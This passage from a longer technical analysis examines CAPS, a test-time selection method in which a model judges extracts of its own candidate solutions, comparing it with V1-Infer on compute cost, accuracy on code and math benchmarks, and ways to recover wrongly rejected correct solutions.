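The difference between the two versions matters because the last 50 words of the reasoning may include the algorithm's name, its speed, or a note that the model checked it on an example. A judge that rejects programs accurately with this help might not do so from 20 lines of code alone, so a developer who keeps only the finished programs can't assume the same results. The reasoning can also mislead the judge, for example by describing a fast method that the program doesn't implement.

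The amount of code the judge sees may also differ. If lines average 40 characters, 500 characters is about 12 lines, enough to fit a short program entirely. The pair-counting programs in the earlier example have only about 200 characters each, so the judge would see the wrong inequality that a five-line extract left out.

In mathematics, the two versions can show different errors. The candidate that miscounted the balls in the bag and then calculated correctly might well mention nine balls in its first 50 words, and a judge that had read the problem could spot the mistake. In a long solution, a window around the final answer would miss the miscount but could show an arithmetic error in the last few steps, which the appendix version might leave out.

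### What one run costs

Let T₂ stand for the cost of a comparison on full views, which is the 8,500 tokens calculated earlier. A comparison on partial views has the same 500 tokens of instructions but only two short extracts, so its cost is

T₁ = 2 × 250 + 500 = 1,000 tokens

The cost ratio ρ is T₁/T₂, or about 0.12. The partial-view round makes 8 comparisons, the full-view round 4 and the final 6, so the total is

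8T₁ + 4T₂ + 6T₂ = (10 + 8ρ)T₂ ≈ 10.9T₂

With CAPS, the judge therefore reads 93,000 tokens per problem, about as much as in 11 full comparisons. With V1-Infer, it reads 408,000 tokens over 48 comparisons. The final uses 51,000 of the CAPS tokens, while the round that eliminates half the pool uses only 8,000.

The formula predicts that CAPS uses 23% of V1-Infer's compute, and Lin and colleagues measured an average of 25.4% on code. The prediction is much less accurate in mathematics, where they measured 50.4%. They attribute this to shorter solutions, which make T₂ smaller and so raise ρ. But that can't fully explain the gap, because even if ρ were 1 and the extracts took as much compute as full solutions, 18 comparisons would use only 37.5% as much compute as 48. Merging should reduce CAPS's compute further, since about half of the contest problems leave nothing to compare. Keeping the longest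 candidate from each group may explain part of the gap, because it makes the full views longer than average.

### Where the saving comes from

Lin and colleagues don't say how much of the saving comes from partial views, but their formulas make it possible to calculate this. The calculation needs one intermediate case, in which the judge makes the same 18 comparisons as in CAPS but reads every candidate in full:

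| Method | Cost in full comparisons | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| V1-Infer | 48 | 408,000 |
| CAPS with full views throughout | 18 | 153,000 |
| CAPS | 10.9 | 93,000 |

Making fewer comparisons saves 30T₂, or 255,000 tokens, which is 81% of the total saving. Partial views save the other 19%, which is 7.1T₂, or 60,000 tokens. The two contributions are closer when each is measured against the tokens left to save. Making fewer comparisons reduces token use by 62.5%, and partial views then reduce what remains by 39%.

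By this calculation, CAPS would use about 1.6 times as much compute if the judge saw full views throughout. Lin and colleagues put the figure at about 4 times. They may have taken it from comparing CAPS with V1-Infer, which uses about four times as much compute but also makes many more comparisons.

A larger pool wouldn't explain the difference. Only the first round uses extracts, and it accounts for at most about half of the comparisons. For a pool of N candidates, where N is 8, 16, 32 and so on, the total is (N + 2)T₂ with full views throughout and (N/2 + 2 + ρN/2)T₂ with partial views in the first round. As the pool grows, the ratio of the first total to the second approaches 2/(1 + ρ), or about 1.8. Even if reading the extracts added nothing to the total, the ratio would stay below 2.

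This affects how attractive partial views are. Full views throughout gave slightly higher accuracy in the experiments, and a developer might accept using 60% more tokens for that, but not 300% more. Other simple formats also come fairly close to CAPS in token use. An ordinary knockout with full views uses only 37% more tokens. But it has fewer chances to correct a bad verdict near the end, because it chooses among the last four candidates with three comparisons instead of six. A majority vote in each match, as in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, would help, but with three judgments per match, a knockout of sixteen would use 382,500 tokens, nearly as many as V1-Infer.

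### How much a shorter extract can save

Half of the tokens in a partial-view comparison are instructions, which don't get shorter when the extract does. This limits what a shorter extract can save. The same formulas give the cost of CAPS for other extract lengths:

| Tokens per extract | Tokens per partial-view comparison | Tokens for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 89,000 |
| 125 | 750 | 91,000 |
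| 250 (CAPS) | 1,000 | 93,000 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 97,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 105,000 |
| 2,000 | 4,500 | 121,000 |
| 4,000 (full view) | 8,500 | 153,000 |

Halving the extract to 125 tokens would reduce total compute by about 2%, and doubling it to 500 would increase it by 4%. With 1,000 tokens, the judge would see a quarter of an average candidate, and CAPS would still use only 26% as much compute as V1-Infer. Extracts longer than 250 tokens would therefore be worthwhile if they prevented even a few wrong rejections.

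Lin and colleagues used prefix caching, which lets the hardware process the opening of a prompt once and reuse the result in later calls that begin the same way. The repeated instructions and problem statement therefore take slightly less computing power than their length suggests, so a shorter extract saves a somewhat larger share of the total computing power than token counts indicate.

A more important omission is the text the judge writes. Lin and colleagues count only the tokens it reads, although they instruct it to reason step by step before every verdict, including those on extracts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which also has models check solutions, counts both. Suppose the judge writes 2,000 tokens per comparison, whichever view it sees. A partial-view comparison then uses 3,000 tokens and a full one 10,500, so ρ rises from 0.12 to 0.29. CAPS still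 uses only about a quarter as many tokens as V1-Infer, because it makes fewer comparisons, but the partial views account for 16% of the saving instead of 19%.

The real effect would be larger, because the judge takes longer to write a token than to read one. Having the judge answer without an explanation can avoid most of this extra time. *Mid-Harness* includes a version in which the judge writes a single token, A or B, and the software uses the probabilities the model gave to the two letters.

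## What the CAPS experiments show about partial views

Lin and colleagues found that CAPS chose correct solutions slightly more often than V1-Infer, while its judge read far fewer tokens. But CAPS also changes how many comparisons the judge makes and which candidates it compares, so this result doesn't show that partial views work. A further experiment that isolates the effect of partial views suggests that using extracts in the first round lowers accuracy on code by a little over half a percentage point.

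### The main comparison

The experiments used four open-weight models: Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B and the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-4B. The Thinking version writes long reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version does not. Each model wrote sixteen candidates per problem and then judged them itself. The models were tested on five benchmarks, which made 20 settings. Three benchmarks were coding sets: LiveCodeBench-v5, LiveCodeBench-v6 and CodeContests, which has 165 problems. The other two were the 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, American high-school mathematics contests with 30 problems each.

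Every selection method chose from the same pools, so none had better candidates to choose from. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the hidden tests. The table gives the average Pass@1, along with separate averages for code and mathematics calculated from the individual results.

| Method | All 20 settings | Code (12) | Mathematics (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 37.7% | 33.7% | 43.8% |
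| Pointwise scoring | 40.6% | 36.5% | 46.6% |
| V1-Infer | 46.5% | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| CAPS | 48.2% | 44.8% | 53.3% |

CAPS did better than pointwise scoring in all 20 settings and better than V1-Infer in 14. Its lead over V1-Infer comes entirely from code, where it was ahead in ten of twelve settings and by nearly three points on average. In mathematics, each method was ahead in four settings, by a single problem each time, and each got 128 out of 240 right across the four models and both contests. CAPS used about a quarter of V1-Infer's judge tokens on code and half in mathematics.

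Both methods leave many correct solutions unselected. On LiveCodeBench-v5, CAPS closed 50–76% of the gap between a single attempt and Pass@16, depending on the model. On the mathematics contests it closed only 22–42%.

In Lin and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-14B on LiveCodeBench-v6, CAPS improved on a single attempt by 12.3 points on easy problems, 8.3 on medium ones and 3.5 on hard ones, although they say that selection helps most on hard problems. Singh and colleagues did find the largest gains on hard problems, where V1-Infer raised GPT-OSS-20B from 40.2% to 63.9%. A weaker model may seldom write a correct solution to a hard problem, and may not recognize one when it does.

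### Reading everything in full

To isolate the partial view, Lin and colleagues ran CAPS again with the judge reading whole candidates in every round. They did this for all four models on two coding benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | V1-Infer | CAPS | CAPS with full views throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, LiveCodeBench-v6 | 58.8% | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, CodeContests | 30.9% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
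| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench-v6 | 37.4% | 38.9% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, CodeContests | 7.9% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, LiveCodeBench-v6 | 51.9% | 52.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, CodeContests | 40.6% | 44.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LiveCodeBench-v6 | 64.1% | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, CodeContests | 30.9% | 29.4% | 30.0% |

Replacing partial views with full ones raised CAPS's Pass@1 by 0.5 to 0.7 points in all eight settings, so partial views can't be the reason it outperformed V1-Infer. CAPS led V1-Infer by an average of 1.9 points in these settings with partial views, and would have led by 2.5 with full views.

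The loss is small compared with the 2–3 points lost when pairs were random or the 1.1–2.4 points lost when every verdict had the same weight.

The accuracy lost with partial views also seems worth accepting for the tokens saved. By the earlier estimate, reading everything in full adds 60,000 tokens per problem, for about six more correct answers per thousand problems. Those tokens seem better used on a larger pool of candidates. When Qwen3-14B wrote 32 candidates instead of 16 on LiveCodeBench-v6, the Pass@1 of CAPS rose from 59.5% to 63.4%. The judge read about 102,000 more tokens per problem, though the model also had to write the extra candidates.

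The gains in all eight settings are weaker evidence than they appear. One problem is worth 0.76 points on LiveCodeBench-v6 and 0.61 on CodeContests, so each gain amounts to about one problem. If the two versions chose differently on even five problems in each setting, chance alone would usually move the result by a problem or two in either direction, yet the eight gains are nearly identical.

Some of the scores are also arithmetically odd. GPT-OSS-20B's scores of 29.4% and 30.0% on CodeContests correspond to 48.5 and 49.5 correct answers out of 165. Lin and colleagues averaged three runs, but the average of three whole numbers can't end in .5.

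Both versions of CAPS also included the rescue step, which may have hidden some of the damage from partial views. There is no full-view run for mathematics, where Lin and colleagues think partial views can do the most harm.

### Where the lead comes from

If partial views don't explain the lead over V1-Infer, something else about CAPS or the comparison must. Lin and colleagues credit the choice of pairs. As evidence, they report that when the judge made 48 full-view comparisons between random pairs, the selected candidate was correct about as often as a single attempt, averaging 0.4 points worse over six settings.

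This is hard to believe. Suppose that half of sixteen candidates are correct, and that the judge picks the correct one in 75% of the pairs that contain one of each, which is about the accuracy Lin and colleagues report for V1-Infer on code. With random opponents, a correct candidate wins 63% of its comparisons on average and an incorrect one wins 37%. The candidate with the best record should usually be correct, so the method should do much better than a random choice.

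Other experiments also conflict with this result. Singh and colleagues found random pairing only 3.8 points behind V1-Infer. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) later reran V1-Infer with its original code and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Their method, SCORPIO, splits candidates into random groups of four and has the judge score each group in one call. With pools of 128 candidates, SCORPIO roughly matched V1-Infer on LiveCodeBench-v6. On HMMT and a set of puzzles, it beat the better of V1-Infer and pointwise scoring by 2–7 points.

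The random baseline in the CAPS experiments may well have had a fault in the judging or the scoring. V1-Infer used the same scoring scheme in those experiments, so the same fault could have lowered its results too.

The settings for V1-Infer differed as well. Lin and colleagues say they followed the published settings, but they paired candidates within three places of each other in the ranking and set the minimum weight to 0.05. Singh and colleagues used eight places and a minimum weight of 0.1.

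On CodeContests, Singh and colleagues reported 46.1% for V1-Infer with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compared with 7.9% in the CAPS experiments. Most of that difference must come from the candidates, because a single attempt in the CAPS experiments succeeded only 1.3% of the time. The same model solved 35.3% of LiveCodeBench-v5, so many of its CodeContests programs may have been incomplete or badly formatted, which a judge could notice in almost any view. CAPS had its largest lead, 6.6 points, in this setting, so that lead may have little to do with judging algorithms.

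Lin and colleagues also did not test V1-Infer with fewer than 48 comparisons, though it can run with 16. The judge would then read about 136,000 tokens, 46% more than with CAPS. The extra comparisons may add little. On Terminal-Bench V2, Kwok and colleagues found that V1-Infer reached 64.6% with 1,400 comparisons across the benchmark, 65.6% with 4,200 and 65.5% with 9,800.

Buvanesh and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Let p be the probability that a method scores a particular wrong candidate at least as high as a particular correct one. They split this probability into two parts:

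p = p² + p(1 − p)

Here p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. If the judge ranks a pair at random, p is 0.5 and each part is 0.25. If the judge ranks it wrongly nine times in ten, p is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09. More comparisons can average out inconsistent verdicts, but they can't help when the judge consistently prefers the wrong candidate. After 20 rounds of scoring with SCORPIO, squared bias made up 66–87% of the remaining error.

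That would explain how CAPS can make 18 comparisons instead of 48 without losing accuracy. It also suggests that a partial view should include the fault in a persuasive wrong solution, because otherwise the judge will probably make the same mistake however often it repeats the comparison.

The two teams also seem to use different full views. According to Buvanesh and colleagues, the original V1-Infer setup for GPT-OSS-20B shows the judge only the extracted program on coding problems, without the reasoning. Lin and colleagues include the reasoning in their full view. If programs average less than about 700 tokens, V1-Infer could make all 48 comparisons on complete programs and still use fewer tokens than CAPS does with the reasoning included. CAPS could drop the reasoning too, but its short extracts would then save far fewer tokens.

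### Accuracy on individual pairs

Lin and colleagues explain CAPS's wins and losses by per-pair accuracy, or how often the judge picks the correct candidate when exactly one of the two is correct. They report it for 12 of the 20 settings, and in all 12 the method with the higher per-pair accuracy also had the higher Pass@1. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, per-pair accuracy was 9.2 points higher under CAPS than under V1-Infer on LiveCodeBench-v5, but 9.4 points lower on HMMT. They conclude that CAPS works well when the extracts contain what the judge needs.

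These figures don't isolate the effect of the extracts, because the CAPS figure pools verdicts on extracts with verdicts on full solutions, and V1-Infer compares more close pairs, which are harder to judge.

In a made-up example, every pair contains exactly one correct candidate, and a judge with full views is right on 90% of uneven pairs and 60% of close ones. Extracts lower both rates by 5 percentage points, to 85% and 55%.

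| | Uneven pairs, extracts | Uneven pairs, full views | Close pairs, full views | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1-Infer | 0 | 12 | 36 | 67.5% |
| CAPS | 8 | 4 | 6 | 77.8% |

CAPS appears about ten points more accurate, even though the extracts made the judge worse. A 9.2-point difference in its favor could easily arise this way.

The agreement between per-pair accuracy and Pass@1 isn't strong evidence either. Each method selects its answer using the same verdicts that determine its per-pair accuracy, so the two measures would tend to rise and fall together whatever the judge read.

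On LiveCodeBench-v6, GPT-OSS-20B's per-pair accuracy was 77.2% under V1-Infer and 72.5% under CAPS, and its Pass@1 was 1.8 points lower under CAPS. Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to the judge's dependence on full context. But letting the judge read everything in full recovered only 0.6 of those 1.8 points, and 0.6 of the 1.5 points lost on CodeContests. Most of the loss must have another cause, such as CAPS making fewer comparisons. Its coarser verdicts may also matter.

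Lin and colleagues suggest a rule for developers that CAPS will do better than V1-Infer if per-pair accuracy differs by less than 5 points. This rule also fails for GPT-OSS-20B. Per-pair accuracy dropped by 4.4, 4.6 and 4.7 points in the three reported comparisons, and CAPS did worse each time.

The mathematics figures may come from very few verdicts. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had a per-pair accuracy on HMMT of 26.7% under V1-Infer and 33.3% under CAPS. These could be 4 and 5 out of 15, the number of HMMT problems on which the model's candidates gave different answers. Both rates are far worse than guessing, even though V1-Infer raised the model's Pass@1 from 20.8% to 30.0%, so the accuracy measure may have counted ties as mistakes.

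Lin and colleagues recommend a better test than the one they report. Before using CAPS, a developer would measure the judge's accuracy with extracts and with full solutions on a small set of problems with known answers. If the judge sees the same pairs both times, any difference in accuracy must come from the view or from chance. The set can't be too small, though, because even with 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points if the judge is right with only one of the two views on a fifth of them.

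### A different extract for a reasoning model

Because a reasoning model's opening lines may contain no program, Lin and colleagues also tried showing the judge the marked final answer, if there was one, and the last 500 tokens. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, this raised Pass@1 from 52.7% to 54.2%. The scores match the model's LiveCodeBench-v6 results, so the gain is probably two problems out of 131. Showing the judge full outputs throughout had reached 53.4%, one problem fewer than with this partial view.

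When the candidate ends with a program, the last 500 tokens often contain most of that program, and sometimes all. The judge may then be checking a nearly complete program without the reasoning, which is different from recognizing an algorithm by its first few lines.

The judge also read fewer tokens, 13.5 million instead of 14.7 million. This is surprising because 500 tokens is twice the average extract length that Lin and colleagues report. The difference is about 9,000 tokens per problem, slightly more than one full comparison uses. Perhaps the new extract led the judge to keep shorter candidates, which used fewer tokens in later rounds.

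This is the only alternative extract that Lin and colleagues report. They didn't test a range of lengths, so their results don't show how accuracy changes between 250 and 4,000 tokens. On code, the full-view results suggest that a longer opening could add only about 0.6 points. The new extract added 1.5 points, which hints that the choice of passage matters more than its length, but a difference of two problems on one model can't establish that.

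### How much the results can support

If CAPS and V1-Infer were equally good, one of them would still be ahead in at least 14 of 20 settings about 12% of the time. That calculation treats the settings as independent, but the four models attempted the same problems, so chance could produce such a split more often. By the same calculation, a split of at least ten to two on code alone would occur about 4% of the time. This is stronger evidence, but the reason for singling out code came from the results themselves.

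Some individual leads are harder to dismiss. With two of the models, CAPS led by 6.4 points, or 18 problems, on LiveCodeBench-v5. A proper test would also need the number of problems that only one of the methods solved, which Lin and colleagues don't report.

Averaging three runs adds little information because all three used the same random seeds and the judge always chose its most probable next token. Every mathematics score for CAPS and V1-Infer equals a whole number of problems out of 30, which is consistent with all three runs giving the same result. The averages therefore don't show how much the scores would change with new candidates.

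The mathematics contests are too small to reveal a modest effect. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and all sixteen candidates gave the same answer on about half the problems. That leaves only 14–17 problems per model and contest where selection could make a difference.

The order of the candidates may also have influenced the verdicts, because language models often favor a solution because of its position. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* controls for this by making each comparison in both orders and keeping a preference only if the verdicts agree. Lin and colleagues report no such check. The bias may be stronger when the judge sees only extracts, since it has less evidence to counteract the effect of position.

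One of the CAPS case studies doesn't match the algorithm. After merging reduces sixteen candidates to six, the judge makes nine comparisons on extracts and six on full solutions. The algorithm requires only three comparisons on extracts for six candidates, and would require only eight even without merging. The case study also describes eleven programs with the same boxed answer, although CAPS merges programs by their text and coding problems normally have no boxed answer.

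There appears to be no published rerun of CAPS by another team. Buvanesh and colleagues didn't test it, and neither did Kwok and colleagues.

The CAPS experiments used models of up to about 20 billion parameters and included no long agentic tasks. Selection still matters for much stronger systems. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 4, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds raises the success rate by 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

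Agents' transcripts can be far longer than contest solutions, so partial views could save more reading there. Two experiments already use shortened views for the final choice as well as for rejection. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches for each of 300 real software bugs. The judge saw the bug report and the patches, but not the rest of the code or the agent's transcript. The patches chosen by V1-Infer fixed 33.3% of the bugs, compared with 26.3% for the first patch.

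Buvanesh and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro make eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench-2.1 and then compare summaries of the attempts. Its accuracy leveled off about 9 points below Pass@8 as it repeated the comparisons. Some of that gap may come from details the summaries left out, but we can't tell how much without a run on full transcripts.

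## How often a correct solution is rejected, and how it can be recovered

A judge that keeps only one candidate from each pair can eliminate every correct solution in the pool. How often this happens depends on the judge's accuracy and on how many correct candidates the pool contains.

### One round of halving

A judge compares sixteen candidates in eight random pairs and keeps one from each pair. In a mixed pair, which has one correct and one wrong candidate, the judge keeps the correct one with probability a. In the other pairs, its choice doesn't affect whether the survivor is correct, because the candidates are either both correct or both wrong.

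Let a be 0.7. A lone correct candidate always faces a wrong one, so it survives 70% of the time. Two correct candidates have a 1 in 15 chance of meeting each other, and then one of them is sure to survive. Otherwise each faces a wrong candidate, and the judge removes both with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The chance that at least one survives is

1/15 × 1 + 14/15 × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.92

The same reasoning gives the chance that at least one correct candidate survives in other cases:

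| Correct candidates among 16 | a = 0.6 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 85.1% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

A second correct candidate reduces the risk of losing every correct solution more than a much better judge does, so the risk is greatest on hard problems, where pools contain fewer correct candidates. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, 56% of its pools of sixteen contain a correct solution, and two thirds of those contain only one. With a = 0.7, a single halving round loses every correct solution in 22% of the pools that had any. If the model succeeds on 30% of its attempts, it does so in about 2%.

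In mathematics, CAPS starts by merging candidates that give the same answer, so it can reject a correct answer even on easier problems. If ten of sixteen candidates reach the correct answer, merging turns them into one entry, and a single wrong verdict on two extracts can remove it. Majority voting would have chosen the correct answer. CAPS does pair a popular answer with an unpopular one, which may make the comparison easier, but if the verdict is wrong, the other nine correct candidates are no longer available to select.

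A judge that reads every candidate in full can still reject a correct one. If its accuracy is 75% on full views and 70% on extracts, a lone correct candidate judged from an extract has a 30% risk of rejection, and only 5 points of that come from using the extract. Lin and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.5–0.7 points on code, but that average includes many problems where the pool had no correct candidate or plenty of them. The loss on problems with exactly one correct candidate could be several times as large.

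### The rescue step in CAPS

Before the final, an optional rescue step in CAPS compares the scores of the best eliminated candidate and the weakest finalist. The eliminated candidate returns if the two scores differ by at most a margin δ, or by at most 2δ if no other candidate shares its signature. Lin and colleagues chose the wider margin because a judge can misjudge a correct solution written in an unusual style. They give δ as 0.15 in the text and 0.20 in a table of settings.

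When the rescue step adds a fifth finalist, the final needs ten full comparisons instead of six, which adds 34,000 tokens. This happens on only 10–15% of problems, so the average increase is at most about 5,100 tokens per problem. Removing the step lowered Pass@1 by 1.5–2.3 points on LiveCodeBench-v6 and by 0.6–1.2 on CodeContests, depending on the model. The step is therefore a much better use of tokens than full views in the first round, although the largest gain is only three problems out of 131.

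Under Lin and colleagues' scoring rules, rescue can seldom protect against mistakes on extracts, although they present it as doing so. A candidate gains nothing from a loss, so one that the judge rejects on extracts has a score of 0, or 0.025 after a tie. A candidate that the judge rejects in the full-view round has normally won once already, so it has at least 0.22. Only the highest-scoring eliminated candidate is eligible for rescue, and that will nearly always be one that lost on full views. A candidate that loses on extracts also scores 0 whether the judge was certain or almost undecided, so the margin can't be used to tell a narrow loss from a clear one.

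The rescue step is better suited to close decisions between candidates the judge has seen in full. If two candidates enter the full-view round with scores of 0.67 and the judge prefers one with low confidence, the winner's score rises to 0.89. The gap of 0.22 is within the looser margin, so the loser may return. The gains on code probably come mostly from such cases. If so, rescue hid little of the damage from partial views in the earlier comparison.

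One CAPS case study describes a correct graph program that the judge rejected after seeing only extracts and that rescue then restored. With sixteen distinct candidates, this could happen only if all four losers of the full-view round had survived the first round on ties. Such a recovery is more plausible in mathematics, where merging can leave eight or fewer candidates. The pool can then go straight from the partial-view round to the final, in which case every eliminated candidate lost on extracts, and rescue can restore a unique answer if the weakest finalist won with low confidence. Lin and colleagues report no figures for mathematics without rescue.

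Even when rescue works as intended, it brings back only one candidate, which still has to win the final. If the judge has wrongly eliminated two candidates, at least one of them remains eliminated.

### Reading more when the judge is unsure

A more direct safeguard is escalation, which shows the judge both candidates in full whenever its verdict on the extracts is a tie or has low confidence. For example, a judge might be unsure about 40% of mixed pairs and guess on those, but be right on 83% of the rest, so that a = 0.7. If full views raise its accuracy on the unsure pairs to 65%, a lone correct candidate survives 76% of the time. If the judge is unsure equally often about other pairs, this adds about 27,000 tokens, less than half of what reading all eight pairs in full would add. But the correct candidate is still rejected 24% of the time, and 10 of those 24 percentage points come from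 confident mistakes, which escalation does not recheck.

Confident mistakes also limited the benefit of escalation in experiments that passed uncertain cases to a different model instead of showing the judge more of the output. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used a decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, as the cheap first stage. Ordinary language-model judges, which cost 16 to 357 times as much, handled the cases where the decision model was uncertain. The decision model's confidence was a useful guide to its errors on most of the test sets, but the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the ideal confidence threshold for each test set.

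This happened because both stages made the same mistakes. On the errors that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. These judges were grading work such as essays and chatbot replies, and both stages saw the same text. Escalating from an extract to a full solution gives the judge new text, which could correct mistakes caused by missing lines. It is less likely to help when the judge misunderstands the problem or distrusts a valid method.

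Developers can also keep more than half of the pool. When the judge is unsure about a pair, keeping both candidates uses about as many tokens as escalating, since each extra survivor needs one more full comparison to remove. A stricter version would give every candidate two comparisons on extracts and eliminate only those that lose both. If errors are independent, a lone correct candidate then survives 91% of the time. But about twelve candidates reach the full-view round, which uses up most of the tokens saved by partial views. The whole run takes roughly 135,000 tokens, compared with 93,000 for CAPS and 153,000 with full views throughout.

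Keeping more candidates adds less computation in mathematics, where a pool may have only a few distinct answers. Ma and Zhang, in *Adaptive Tournament Answer Pooling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept up to eight answers with the most support and compared summaries of their reasoning in a knockout tournament, with three judgments per match. The chance of retaining the correct answer rose quickly with the first few answers kept and leveled off at about eight.

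On 30 problems from HMMT 2026, confidence-weighted voting solved 16.0 on average over three runs. The knockout solved another 3.3 and lost none, but it missed 2.0 where the correct answer was among those kept. On the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond, it gained 20 and lost 15 that voting had got right. On another 36, the correct answer was still in the pool but the judge didn't pick it.

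### What a knockout can guarantee

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, proved that a knockout can become as reliable as a developer wants under two assumptions. The model must have some chance g of writing a correct solution. And for every possible pair of a correct and a wrong solution, the judge must prefer the correct one with probability at least c, where c is above one half. With N candidates in random pairs and a majority vote over K judgments in each match, the probability of a wrong final answer is at most

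(1 − g)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · e^(−2K(c − ½)²)

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct solution. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct solution loses to a wrong one during the tournament's log₂ N rounds (four for sixteen candidates). The bound is conservative. With c = 0.7, getting the second term below 5% takes 55 judgments per match, whereas Chen and colleagues used two or four in their knockout experiments.

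They also proved that more candidates are enough, even if the number of judgments per match stays fixed. If a share p of the candidates is correct before a round, the expected share afterward is at least

p + (2a − 1) · p(1 − p)

where a is now the lowest accuracy on any mixed pair. With a = 0.7 and p = 5%, one round raises the share only to 6.9%. The winner among sixteen candidates is then correct about 17% of the time, and the winner among 1,024 about 68% of the time. So this guarantee depends on sampling far more candidates, and it offers little protection to a lone correct solution in a small pool.

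The requirement that the judge favor the correct solution in *every* pair fails if even one wrong solution usually beats the correct one. Chen and colleagues therefore also analyzed a league, which ranks each candidate by its average result against several opponents. A league can tolerate a consistent mistake on a particular pair, provided some correct solution has a higher average win rate than every wrong one. It still fails if a wrong solution beats nearly every opponent.

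In experiments on GPQA, a combination of two open-weight models improved from 45% to 55% accuracy as the pool grew to 64 candidates. On questions where the judge appeared to favor correct solutions and the pool was mixed, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% before leveling off.

### When the judge repeats its mistakes

More votes help little when a judge keeps making the same mistakes, as Buvanesh and colleagues found. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled each judge repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. The correlation between a judge's errors across samples, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

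Yang and colleagues model this by letting the judge's chance of being right vary from pair to pair, following a beta distribution with mean a and correlation r. For a = 0.7, the formula gives these results for a majority of three votes:

| Correlation r | Accuracy with three votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

The model's predictions were within 2 points of the measured accuracy, while predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8–9 points. In CAPS, the judge always outputs its most probable next token, so repeating the same prompt would normally return the same verdict. To be useful, a second judgment would need a different prompt, such as one that reorders the candidates or extracts a different passage.

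Shared errors also weaken the protection that a second correct candidate provides. If both correct candidates use a method that the judge distrusts, it may reject both for the same reason. In the extreme case, where it is either right about both or wrong about both, the chance that at least one survives drops from 92% to

1/15 + 14/15 × 0.7 ≈ 0.72

Using different models as judges helps more, but less than the same number of independent judges would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the panel's majority vote.

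A model that judges its own candidates, as in CAPS, may be especially likely to accept wrong ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer.

### Running a few tests instead of reading a few lines

For code, running a few tests is a partial check that hardly ever rejects a correct program. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) removed the programs that failed a few tests and had a ranker choose among the rest, a method they call staged verification. The ranker is a small language model trained to score a whole program in a single pass. The table shows results with a 1.5-billion-parameter ranker on CodeContests, for programs written by Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. Accuracy is the chance that the top-ranked of 64 programs is correct.

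| Method | Accuracy | Programs checked per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker alone | 6.3% | 23 |
| One test, then ranker | 16.9% | 58 |
| Ten tests, then ranker | 18.1% | 66 |
| Ten tests, then the most common program | 17.1% | 121 |
| Full test suite | 20.7% | 3 |

Overall, Orlanski and colleagues report that staged verification was 11.64 times as fast as the full test suite and 8.26% less accurate, in relative terms. Most of the accuracy came from the tests, since ten tests followed by a simple vote scored within a point of ten tests followed by the ranker.

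The ranker was given every program in full but still scored many with tiny bugs too highly. One such bug was using `/` instead of `//`, which gives a fraction where the program needs a whole number. Running a single test often exposed these bugs. Quick checks that removed few programs were less useful. For example, a style checker removed only 2.6% of programs on average, and when paired with a smaller ranker, it slowed the process on all four benchmarks.

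A test and an extract catch different faults, because a test runs the whole program on one input, while an extract shows only part of the program but doesn't depend on the input. In the pair-counting task, a small test could catch the wrong inequality but not the slow double loop, while the first five lines reveal only the loop.

The more important difference is that tests almost never reject a lone correct program, because a failure proves that the program is wrong if the test itself is right. The main exception in this experiment is a correct program that runs too long for the quick tests, which allowed 3 seconds, but not for the full suite, which allowed 30. Tests also don't have to remove half of the pool, so they never force a choice between two correct programs.

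This makes it sensible to run any available tests before showing extracts to a judge. Where there are no tests, as in most mathematics, the developer has to rely on the judge's accuracy.

### When a partial check pays

Let b be the judge's accuracy on mixed pairs with full views, and m the number of correct candidates among sixteen. Using extracts in the first round raises the chance of losing all the correct candidates by

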